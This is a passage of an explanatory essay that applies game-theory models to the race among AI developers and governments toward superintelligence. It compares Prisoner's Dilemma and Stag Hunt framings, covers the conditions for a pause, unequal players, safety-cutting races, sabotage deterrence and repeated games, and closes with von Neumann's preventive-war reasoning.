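P = *p*D

S = −(1 − *p*)W + *p*D

W doesn't appear in P because the chances of winning and losing cancel out. P is always better than S unless doom is certain, so a player should build if its rival does. The type of game therefore depends on whether building alone is better than a shared pause. It is better, and building is dominant, when

*p* < W / (W + |D|)

where |D| is the size of the loss from doom. Below this threshold, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above it, the game is a Stag Hunt. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1 and D = −9), the threshold is 10 percent.

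| Payoff | What the player and the other do | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The player builds, the other pauses | 0.5 | −1 |
| R | Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| P | Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| S | The player pauses, the other builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5 percent, a player gains 0.5 by building while the other pauses, so a promise to pause isn't credible. At 20 percent, it loses 1 by doing the same. It would still build if it expected the other to build, because losing 1.8 is better than losing 2.6.

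Ash's figure of 50 percent is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The post's author considers even the ninefold figure conservative, since doom would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction. One reader replied that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, because the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe as it wished, but doubted that real decision-makers think this way.

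The model is about building superintelligence, but it also applies to starting full RSI if that would lead to superintelligence before anyone could stop it.

### How much trust does a pause need?

Even in a Stag Hunt, a player has to judge how likely the other is to pause. Call that probability *q*. Building brings the same benefit whatever the other does. If the other pauses, the builder gets a chance of winning worth (1 − *p*)W instead of nothing. If the other builds, an even race replaces a certain defeat, which is also worth (1 − *p*)W. The cost of building is the added risk of doom, *p*|D|, but a player adds this risk only if the other would have paused. If the other builds anyway, the danger already exists. Pausing is therefore best when

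*q* > (1 − *p*)W / (*p*|D|)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a player that thinks the chance of doom is 20 percent should pause when it is at least 44 percent sure that the other player will pause too. That threshold rises to 90 percent if the player thinks the chance of doom is 11 percent.

| How bad doom is, compared with winning | Threshold | Trust needed at *p* = 5% | At 11% | At 20% | At 60% |
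|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally large | 50% | Always build | Always build | Always build | 67% |
| 9 times as large | 10% | Always build | 90% | 44% | 7% |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 19% | 8% | 4% | 0.7% |

As a rule of thumb for small risks, a player who estimates *p* at twice the threshold needs to be about 50 percent sure of the other player, and one who estimates it at four times the threshold needs to be about 25 percent sure.

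The post argues that the industry leaders' own estimates make an agreement possible. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more. Altman has said it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said it is probably not negligible. But if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a leader who puts the chance at exactly 10 percent is on the threshold, and would gain nothing by pausing even if certain the rival had paused. An agreement can be possible in theory and still need more trust than the players have. If doom is 99 times as bad, a leader with the same estimate needs very little trust. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad doom would be compared with how good victory would be, which nobody can measure.

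Ash's fear of losing also matters more than the post suggests. The post is correct that the threshold doesn't depend on L, the payoff for losing, so fear of a rival's victory can't turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. But it does make pausing alone more dangerous. If losing to the rival were as bad as doom (L = −9), a player who put the risk at 20 percent would have to be 80 percent sure that the other would pause, up from 44 percent.

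The American and Chinese governments seem to trust each other very little. *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, says that China publicly dismissed the American companies' call for a slowdown as a stalling tactic. President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks it would give China the lead.

In a Stag Hunt, an agreement to pause needs no penalties once inspections show each side that the other has paused, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma, inspections can protect the agreement only if someone punishes or stops violators.

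One side could also pause first, visibly. If both put the risk at 20 percent, the rival would prefer a shared pause, worth 0, to building alone, worth −1. But the side that pauses first risks a payoff of −2.6 if it has misjudged its rival, and the rival must be able to tell a real pause from a staged one.

### Do the dangers add up?

In the LessWrong model, two projects are no more dangerous than one, because only the winner's system matters. The game changes a lot if a second project adds to the danger.

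Vincent Conitzer, a game theorist and AI researcher, attended an October 2026 meeting organised by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, where attendees disagreed about whether RSI is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he tested the idea with a game in which two players each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts it gains 1. Each RSI process causes expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally.

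If the damage adds up, each player gets 1 − 2*r* when both start. When only one starts, that player gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. Conitzer then supposes the damage doesn't add up at all, so each gets 1 − *r* when both start. This could happen if, no matter who starts it, RSI either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which.

| Payoff | Who starts RSI | Adds up, *r* = 1/4 | Adds up, *r* = 3/4 | Adds up, *r* = 3/2 | Doesn't add up, *r* = 3/2 |
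|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Only the player | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| R | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | Both | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| S | Only the other | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |

When the damage adds up and *r* is 1/4, starting RSI is dominant, but there is no dilemma because both players end up better off than if neither had started. When *r* is 3/4, starting is still dominant but both end up worse off, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When *r* is 3/2, a player who starts RSI loses more than it gains whatever the other does, so not starting is dominant. Conitzer says that most people at the meeting would have put *r* much higher than that.

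If a second player starting RSI adds no further damage, the same *r* of 3/2 produces a Stag Hunt. A player whose rival has started RSI already faces all the danger, so it gains 1 by starting too. If neither has started, neither wants to start first.

Whether the damage adds up determines whether a rival's recklessness gives a player a reason to be reckless. If every process does its own damage, starting one does a player the same harm whatever the rival does. But if the first process already does all the damage, starting a second adds none.

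Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. His model can be extended to that case by letting a second process add a fraction *a* of the damage done by the first. Each player then gets 1 − (1 + *a*)*r* when both start RSI.

| Damage added by a second process | Both prefer that both start | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Not starting is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *r* below 1 | Never | *r* above 1 | Never |
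| Half as much as the first | *r* below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Above 2 |
| As much as the first | *r* below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

In all three cases, starting RSI stops being dominant when *r* reaches 1, where a player acting alone would lose more than it gained. A Prisoner's Dilemma therefore requires a risk that each player would take if it were alone. People who say that RSI would be madness even without rivals, but that competition forces them to pursue it, are describing a Stag Hunt.

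How much danger each additional project adds depends on why AI systems fail. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, two projects will probably fail for the same reason, so the second adds little danger. If accidents result from individual companies' carelessness, a second project would add more. A winner that could quickly block its rivals would limit the danger from later projects.

Conitzer sets the benefit from someone else's RSI at 0 and says that a positive or negative number wouldn't affect his argument. A different number wouldn't change when starting RSI is the dominant strategy, but it can change whether the players end up worse off than if neither had started. If a rival's RSI lowers a player's payoff by 1 on top of the damage, as it might in a struggle for world power, both players get −1/2 instead of 1/2 when *r* is 1/4 and the damage adds up. The harmless game then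 becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Rivalry can therefore create a dilemma even when the shared danger is small, as also happens below the threshold in the LessWrong model.

### Candles in a flammable house

Conitzer finds the Stag Hunt an odd analogy because hunting a stag takes effort, whereas players can avoid RSI by doing nothing. He suggests a different story, in which two people who like candles live in separate halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle in either half will burn the whole house down, so neither tenant would light one if living there alone. But if one tenant lights candles every evening, the other gains no safety by going without them.

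Both tenants may keep lighting candles, but it is hard to see why they would have started. Conitzer's best explanation is that they formed the habit when the candles were tiny and safe, and now the shop sells only large ones. AI companies may similarly have become used to racing when their models could do little harm, and may expect one another to continue now that the stakes have changed.

In the LessWrong model, this corresponds to *p* rising above the threshold. Building is at first the best choice whatever the others do, but later it is best only because everyone expects the others to build. A public agreement could then change the outcome by changing those expectations. Conitzer thinks people should be able to coordinate on the safer choice. He also worries that his story makes the danger sound better understood than it is, since people who study RSI disagree about what might happen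 if it takes off.

### Changing the assumptions

The boundaries between the games move when the assumptions change. The table shows which game the players are in at each chance of doom, with W = 1 and D = −9 unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption | Both prefer racing to a shared pause | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Pausing is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong model | Never | Below 10% | Above 10% | Never |
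| Losing is half as bad as winning is good | Below 2.7% | 2.7% to 10% | Above 10% | Never |
| Winning and losing matter a fifth as much | Never | Below 2.2% | Above 2.2% | Never |
| The loser's AI is just as dangerous | Never | Below 10% | 10% to 11.1% | Above 11.1% |
| A pause only halves the risk, then both build | Never | Below 18.2% | Above 18.2% | Never |

Both sides can prefer a race to a mutual pause if losing isn't so bad. Some readers of the LessWrong post thought that a rival's victory would probably still lead to a good future, because most people share many of the same values. An even race then has a positive value on average, and if the chance of doom is small enough, both sides would rather race than pause together. In that case the race isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, though people outside it may object to the risk.

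Several writers doubt that there would be a single winner. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, and AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers it unlikely that either country could keep a decisive lead for long. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* challenges supporters of a race to explain what a country gains by getting there a year or two early if it then lets its rival catch up. If these writers are right, both the prize for winning and the cost of losing are smaller. When each is a fifth as large, a 5 percent chance of doom no longer produces a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a player needs to be only 42 percent sure that the other will pause before pausing itself. The argument for racing is therefore strongest for people who expect the largest prize, but that prize depends on a lasting advantage that nobody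 has yet shown to be achievable.

A loser's AI can also be dangerous. If each system has its own independent chance *p* of causing doom, two systems with a 20 percent chance each create a combined risk of 36 percent. If its rival builds, a player then gets −3.24 by building too and −2.6 by pausing, so pausing is dominant. Aligned AI might prevent some of the harm from a rival's uncontrolled system. If it prevented half, pausing would be dominant only when *p* was above about 22 percent. The possibility that pausing is dominant is encouraging, because a player facing a risk above that threshold should pause even if it expects its rival to build.

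### When a pause must end

The value of R, each player's payoff if both pause, is one of the least realistic parts of the model. It is 0 on the assumption that superintelligence then never arrives. If every delay must end, a shared pause only postpones the race, hopefully to a time when the risk is lower.

At a 20 percent risk, racing now is worth −1.8 to each side and building alone is worth −1. If a pause lowers the later risk to 10 percent, the later race is worth −0.9, so each side still slightly prefers to keep the agreement if the other does. But each must be 89 percent sure that the other will keep it, compared with 44 percent for a permanent pause. If the pause lowers the risk only to 12 percent, the later race is worth −1.08. Building alone during the pause is then the better choice, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

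With these payoffs, the pause has to cut the risk by about nine percentage points to avoid this. Good safety research therefore makes an agreement more stable as well as more useful. But people who expect a pause to accomplish little have a reason to break it, even if they consider superintelligence very dangerous.

### Unequal players

The United States is ahead of China, and a leader's interests can differ from a follower's. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both race, and the risk of doom is 5 percent. The leader's average payoff from the race is then 0.31, which is better than its payoff from a shared pause. The follower's average is −1.21, so it would much rather both paused. The leader prefers the race until the risk reaches about 8 percent.

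At 20 percent, both are in a Stag Hunt, but the leader has to be 59 percent sure that the follower will pause, while the follower has to be only 14 percent sure that the leader will. The leader needs more assurance because pausing alone means giving up a race it would probably have won, whereas the follower would probably have lost anyway.

By this reasoning, the side that is behind is better placed to pause first. Grace made a similar suggestion in 2022. If only fear of China stops the United States from accepting limits on AI, then China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to agree. The side that is behind might still refuse to pause if it thought that doing so would keep it in second place permanently.

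### Different beliefs about the danger

The players may also disagree about *p*, which can bring back the race even when one has good reason to stop. If one side puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 5, the less worried side will build whatever the other does. The more worried side knows this, so it builds too and expects a payoff of −1.8. Both would prefer a shared pause to a race, but the less worried side would break it.

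Something like this may be happening now. Mint's *America versus China* contrasts the heads of AI companies, who have called for a slower pace, with Trump, who called their proposal a "sick conspiracy" and said that whoever wins AI wins. He may think the danger is small, or that the prize is large enough to justify it. China's president, Xi Jinping, has warned publicly about losing control of AI, but it is hard to tell from a speech how large he thinks the risk is. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that supporters of racing commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did. Because this claim is about what China's leaders believe and want, it needs evidence about them and can't be established from the structure of the game.

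Even people who agree about the risk may value the outcomes differently. Grace pointed out in Time that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal which company wins, while most other people have little reason to. A leader might hope that superintelligence will save him from dying of old age. If he cared only about his own lifespan and thought that only his own side's victory would save him, his threshold would be 97 percent using Bostrom's life expectancies, the same as for launching at once instead of never. If a rival's success would save him too, he would still want someone to build superintelligence soon, but he would have less reason to race.

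An agreement between players with different beliefs has to satisfy whoever is most tempted to break it. In the example above, the side that puts the risk at 5 percent expects to gain 0.5 by building alone. It would keep to a shared pause if new evidence convinced it that the risk was above 10 percent, or if it expected to lose more than 0.5 on average from penalties for cheating.

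## Why do more detailed models of the race disagree?

In the games so far, each player chose once between building and holding back. In more detailed models, players can also cut corners to go faster, sabotage one another or change course during the race. These models lead to different conclusions about whether holding back makes sense, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how bad a disaster would be and what each player can do about a rival.

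### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

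A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

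Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows any capability, including its own. Both choose the same *s*, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team is also more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which gives

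*s* = µ / (2*e*)

or complete safety if this is above 1. When µ and *e* are both 1, the teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

If both teams know both capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta), the follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. It then gets about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. The follower does better by overtaking whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader has to lower its safety to that level. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

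A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win, but this doesn't make up for the danger in close races. The average gap between two random capabilities is µ/3, so with *e* at 1 and µ no higher than 1, average safety is also µ/3 when the gap is public, compared with µ/2 when no team knows any capabilities, including its own.

I calculated the chances of disaster below from the paper's formulas, with *e* at 1.

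| Teams | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 0% | 11% | 32% |

In this model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives. But if both enmity and µ are low, the race can be safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

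A third team usually makes the race more dangerous. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of three teams wins only a third of the time, so it loses less by being less safe but gains as much from extra speed as it would in a two-team race. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

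### A race that someone must win

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries with the same information and the same view of the risks. Each chooses between developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means giving less attention to safety. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It gets A, the other gets B, and both lose *c* if either accelerates.

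If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's average payoff, before the cost *c*, by

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B)

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if this gain is larger than *c* and, despite the report's title, a Stag Hunt if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 1.2, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if *c* is 0.3 and a Stag Hunt if *c* is 2.

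But a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too, however large *c* is, because Abraham and colleagues assume that a second accelerating country adds no danger. The version of Conitzer's game where the damage doesn't add up makes the same assumption. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

### When self-interest favours a pause

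*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be far worse than losing. A leading state and a following state each decide whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If it pauses and wins, it has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, and a disaster is worth −C to both.

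The leader is ahead by Δ, and a state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15 in effective capability. The more capable state doesn't always win, because the result also depends on chance. A number σ (sigma) sets how much chance matters. If a state would lose with probability *L* when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1

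and prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

C > (0.85W / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × *L* − 1

These thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9 when the states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and σ is 0.1. Both states race if C is below 1.6. They are in a Stag Hunt if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and if it is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

A large lead can produce a different result, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. If the lead is 0.2 and C is 2, the leader would probably win anyway, so it has no reason to take a risk. The follower has little chance of winning unless it races.

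In this model, even if both states "pause," one of them still wins, and its superintelligence is perfectly safe. The model therefore assumes that a moratorium solves the control problem, which makes pausing look better than it would if much of the danger might remain afterward.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence suggests growing concern, but it doesn't show how a government weighs a disaster against beating its main rival, which is what C measures.

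### The case for racing, turned around

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing is extremely dangerous if its supporters' own assumptions are true. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and care most about survival.

A system that could disarm a nuclear power would threaten that country's existence, so that country might attack data centres or chip factories before the system was finished. A system that powerful would also put its owner in great danger if the owner lost control of it. Even if the winner of the race kept control of its system, the few people in charge might be able to use it to overthrow their own government, including a democratic one.

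Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a Stag Hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. A state that builds alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. By the Stag Hunt formula, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why they think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

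The result depends heavily on the assumption that a state gains little by building alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back, and if it were 11, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Building alone might be less dangerous than racing, because a state with no competitor has more time for safety work. A state that builds in secret might also avoid an attack, although Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide such a project.

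The choice is also up to particular leaders. A president who expected to control superintelligence might see the power it would give them at home as a benefit, even if that power was a disaster for the country.

### Adding sabotage

A state can also try to slow its rival down. In Root's one-round model, the economies of the United States and China would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but sabotage is the dominant strategy for both. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds and the option of striking first. Each makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. The two countries can have reason to cooperate against proliferation only when he adds cumulative risks from misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems.

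Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the threat of sabotage to have the opposite effect. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by anything from secretly degrading training runs to physically damaging data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not make such a bid. Plan A's destruction of computers also relies on a threat, but both sides must first agree to the arrangement.

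Sabotage can deter a state from building alone even if it isn't certain to work. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives building alone a payoff of 0.5 at a 5 percent chance of doom, compared with 0 for a shared pause. Suppose a sabotaged project is worth −1 to its owner, and sabotage succeeds with probability *k*. Building alone is then worth 0.5(1 − *k*) − *k*, which is less than the payoff from a shared pause once *k* is above one third.

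But deterrence fails if a state expects to be sabotaged whatever it does, as in Root's one-round game, because it then has no reason to hold back. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues therefore requires each side to spare ordinary AI work and attack only bids for dominance, so each must be able to tell the two apart.

This would be difficult. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Even METR's staff inside Anthropic could estimate the company's pace only within a wide range, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

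Even a fairly accurate spy agency could raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 1 in 20 large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and the agency correctly identifies 90 percent of these bids but also flags 10 percent of ordinary projects. Only about a third of its alarms would be real. A government that acted on all of them would mostly sabotage ordinary projects, and its rival would learn that restraint offered little protection.

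The states would also need to agree on when a project becomes intolerable. AI improves in small steps, and it may be that none of them seems worth a war. If one government sets its limit at an AI that leads half of a company's research, and a rival sets its own at an AI that leads nearly all of it, the rival could cross the first government's limit without realising it. A limit that both sides announced would be clearer, but each would have an incentive to stop just short of it, and recursive self-improvement might then carry a project past it in weeks.

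Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think either country might take that risk if the other's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion, since the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A RAND researcher's essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

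The threat might still have some effect. A government might hesitate even if it thought its rival was probably bluffing, because a small chance of war with a nuclear power is a serious danger. But the same uncertainty makes it easier for a crisis to escalate out of control.

| Model | Choices | Information | Main result | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up | Ranges from none to full knowledge of capabilities | Knowing that a race is close makes it dangerous | Everyone races, and disaster is no worse than a hated rival's victory |
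| Abraham and colleagues | Baseline or accelerated development | Shared and complete | Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt, depending on *c* | A second accelerating country adds no danger |
| Root | Cooperation, sabotage and, later, first strikes | Varies with the version of the game | Mutual sabotage, unless shared risks become large | Sabotage pays whatever the rival does |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | Capabilities known, winner uncertain | Both pause if disaster is bad enough | A pause removes all the risk |
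| Katzke and Futerman | Build or hold back | Enough to verify restraint | Stag Hunt that needs little trust | Building alone is nearly as bad as racing |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Bid for dominance, and sabotage in response | Rivals can recognise a bid | Fear of sabotage deters bids | Sabotage is feasible and credible |

### One race, two answers

Suppose one state leads another by 0.05, both know it, and each considers the other's victory as bad as getting nothing. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.05 to stay ahead, so the chance of disaster is 95 percent.

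Both states pause in Roussel and colleagues' model when σ is 0.1 and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The table shows how the payoffs in this model depend on C. When C is 0, a disaster is no worse than losing, as in the older model.

| Payoff | What the state and its rival do | Leader, C = 0 | Follower, C = 0 | Leader, C = 9 | Follower, C = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | The state races, the rival pauses | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.44 | −0.37 |
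| R | Both pause | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| P | Both race | 0.53 | 0.32 | −0.82 | −1.03 |
| S | The state pauses, the rival races | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.72 | −1.07 |

When C is 0, racing is the dominant strategy for both states, and they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. When C is 9, the leader does better by pausing, no matter what the follower does. The follower would race if the leader raced, but it can work out that the leader will pause, so it pauses too.

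The models therefore disagree because they assign different values to disaster. Changing that one number makes Roussel and colleagues' states race, as the older model predicts. The reverse change, giving disaster a negative value in the older model, makes the leader safer but not always completely safe. If a disaster is worth −C and *e* is 1, the same reasoning as before gives the leader a safety level of Δ(1 + C), up to a maximum of 1. With C at 9 and a lead of 0.05, the safety level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is still 50 percent. At that lead, C would have to reach 19 for the leader to be completely safe.

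The remaining difference comes from the choices each model allows. In the older model, the follower can overtake the leader by cutting safety only slightly more than the gap between them, and the leader has to match the cut. Roussel and colleagues allow only one cut, to a 15 percent risk, and it doesn't guarantee victory. Their model seems closer to a public decision to join or leave a moratorium. The older one seems to better describe a company that shortens its safety tests by a week because a competitor is about to release a model. An agreement between governments could therefore hold while the companies it covers continue to make small cuts in safety.

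### Why repetition may not help

In the usual argument for cooperation, players who meet repeatedly hold back as long as the other does, because a player who cheats gains once and then loses the benefits of cooperation. This can work even in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the players care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, both cheat in the last round because nobody can punish them afterward. Since both will cheat then whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

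A race to AGI ends when a country wins it, so punishment for cheating works only if the cheater doesn't win first. Abraham and colleagues model this with a repeated version of their game, in which AGI arrives in each round with some fixed probability. If either country accelerates, both accelerate in every later round.

Leave aside what the countries earn before AGI arrives, and call the gain from accelerating alone G. A country that cheats gets G − *c* if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't arrive, the country will eventually bear the cost *c*, which it would have avoided by cooperating. From the report's formula, cooperation can last if

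chance that AGI arrives in a round < *c* / G

In the earlier example, with G at 1.2 and *c* at 0.3, the limit is 25 percent. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each month and each side can detect cheating within a month, the threat is strong enough to deter cheating. If detection takes a year, the chance that AGI arrives first is 46 percent, and cheating is the better choice. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice a violation and respond, so faster inspections could make cooperation possible without changing what either side wants.

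But the chance is unlikely to stay fixed, because each advance may bring AGI closer. If both countries could predict that the chance would rise above 25 percent in the tenth round and stay there, they would both accelerate in that round. The threat of future punishment would therefore not deter either country from accelerating in the ninth round, and cooperation would unravel as it does when both know which round is last. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may prevent this, but cooperation still becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is when cooperation matters most.

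The effect of a long wait for AGI depends on what countries earn before it arrives. A long wait makes cooperation easier if two careful countries earn more in each round than two accelerating ones, but it makes cheating more attractive if acceleration brings in more money, as AI companies seem to expect.

### What should rivals know?

Information can help or harm cooperation depending on what it is about. In a Stag Hunt, it helps to know that a rival is keeping its promise. But Armstrong and colleagues show that knowing a rival is close behind can make a race more dangerous. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release models, so rivals often have a fair idea of the gap between them but know much less about what is happening inside each other's laboratories. They may therefore have more of the information that makes a race dangerous than of the information that would help them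 cooperate.

Inspections could reveal both kinds of information. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying without seeing enough to threaten its security. For AI, counting switched-off chips reveals less than examining a model's code or test scores. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because a superintelligence project would probably be distinguishable from civilian AI, but they acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could make the two harder to tell apart.

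Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty makes pausing easier. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example with a gap of 0.05, the follower is willing to join a pause once C is above 1.0 instead of 2.2. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in their equations. There, σ changes how much a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chances.

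Rendall and colleagues think the same uncertainty is dangerous, because two governments that misjudge each other's AI may both expect to win a war. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can't attack each other, so ignorance can't lead to war. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between great powers more stable by bringing clarity. That clarity would reduce the danger of miscalculation, but faster development would give governments less time to deal with the danger of losing control.

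### A third developer

A third developer makes a pause harder to trust, because one builder is enough to end it. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, to pause, a state needs to be more than 11 percent sure that nobody else will build. If two other states decide independently, it must be at least 33 percent sure that each one won't build. In the LessWrong model, at a 20 percent chance of doom, the confidence needed in each rival would rise from 44 percent to 67 percent if the payoffs stayed the same.

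Punishment also becomes less precise. If one of three countries cheats and another accelerates in response, the third suffers even though it kept its promise, and may have to accelerate too. Sabotage could target only the cheat, but it is risky, so the other two countries might each wait for the other to act.

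## Can game theory decide what a developer or government should do?

Even if everyone agreed on one of these models, it would take a further argument to get from the model to advice. People who say that game theory forces us to race usually rely on one like this:

- AI development is a certain kind of game, usually a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- In that game, racing is the rational choice.
- Therefore we should race.

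The second line is correct for a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, if "rational" means choosing whatever brings the highest payoff. But someone has to show that the first line is true of AI, and the conclusion contains a "should" that isn't in the premises.

### Who chose the payoffs?

Whoever builds a game theory model has to choose each country's payoffs, since nobody can look them up, and changing one can reverse the recommendation. In the basic version of Root's model, the two countries sabotage each other, but adding the shared dangers of AI to their payoffs can give them reason to cooperate.

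American strategists had this problem after the Second World War. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built up a nuclear arsenal. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a review of William Poundstone's book about him, reprints his best-known remark, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The review dates the remark to Life magazine in 1950, but it is usually traced to Life's 1957 obituary of him, so the wording is second-hand. Generals, members of Congress and the philosopher Bertrand Russell made similar arguments.

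Let X be the harm from a war now, Y the harm from a later war, and *q* the chance that the later war happens. Attacking first is better when X is less than *q*Y. If the later war is certain and Y grows with every Soviet bomb, each day of waiting adds to the expected harm, which explains von Neumann's hurry. But if X is 40 and Y is 100, attacking makes sense only when *q* is above 40 percent.

People disputed these quantities at the time. Time's *Background For War* reported in 1950 that nobody knew how many bombs the Soviet Union had, though it was probably more than 10 and fewer than 60. Time also expected the Red Army to overrun Western Europe, which would have made X very large. Attacking first also went against a powerful American ideal of never throwing the first blow, as the historian Gian Gentile notes, and this drawback is easy to leave out of a calculation.

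The later war never came. That outcome is eight times as likely if *q* was 20 percent as if it was 90 percent, so it is evidence against von Neumann's assumption, though the world may have been lucky.

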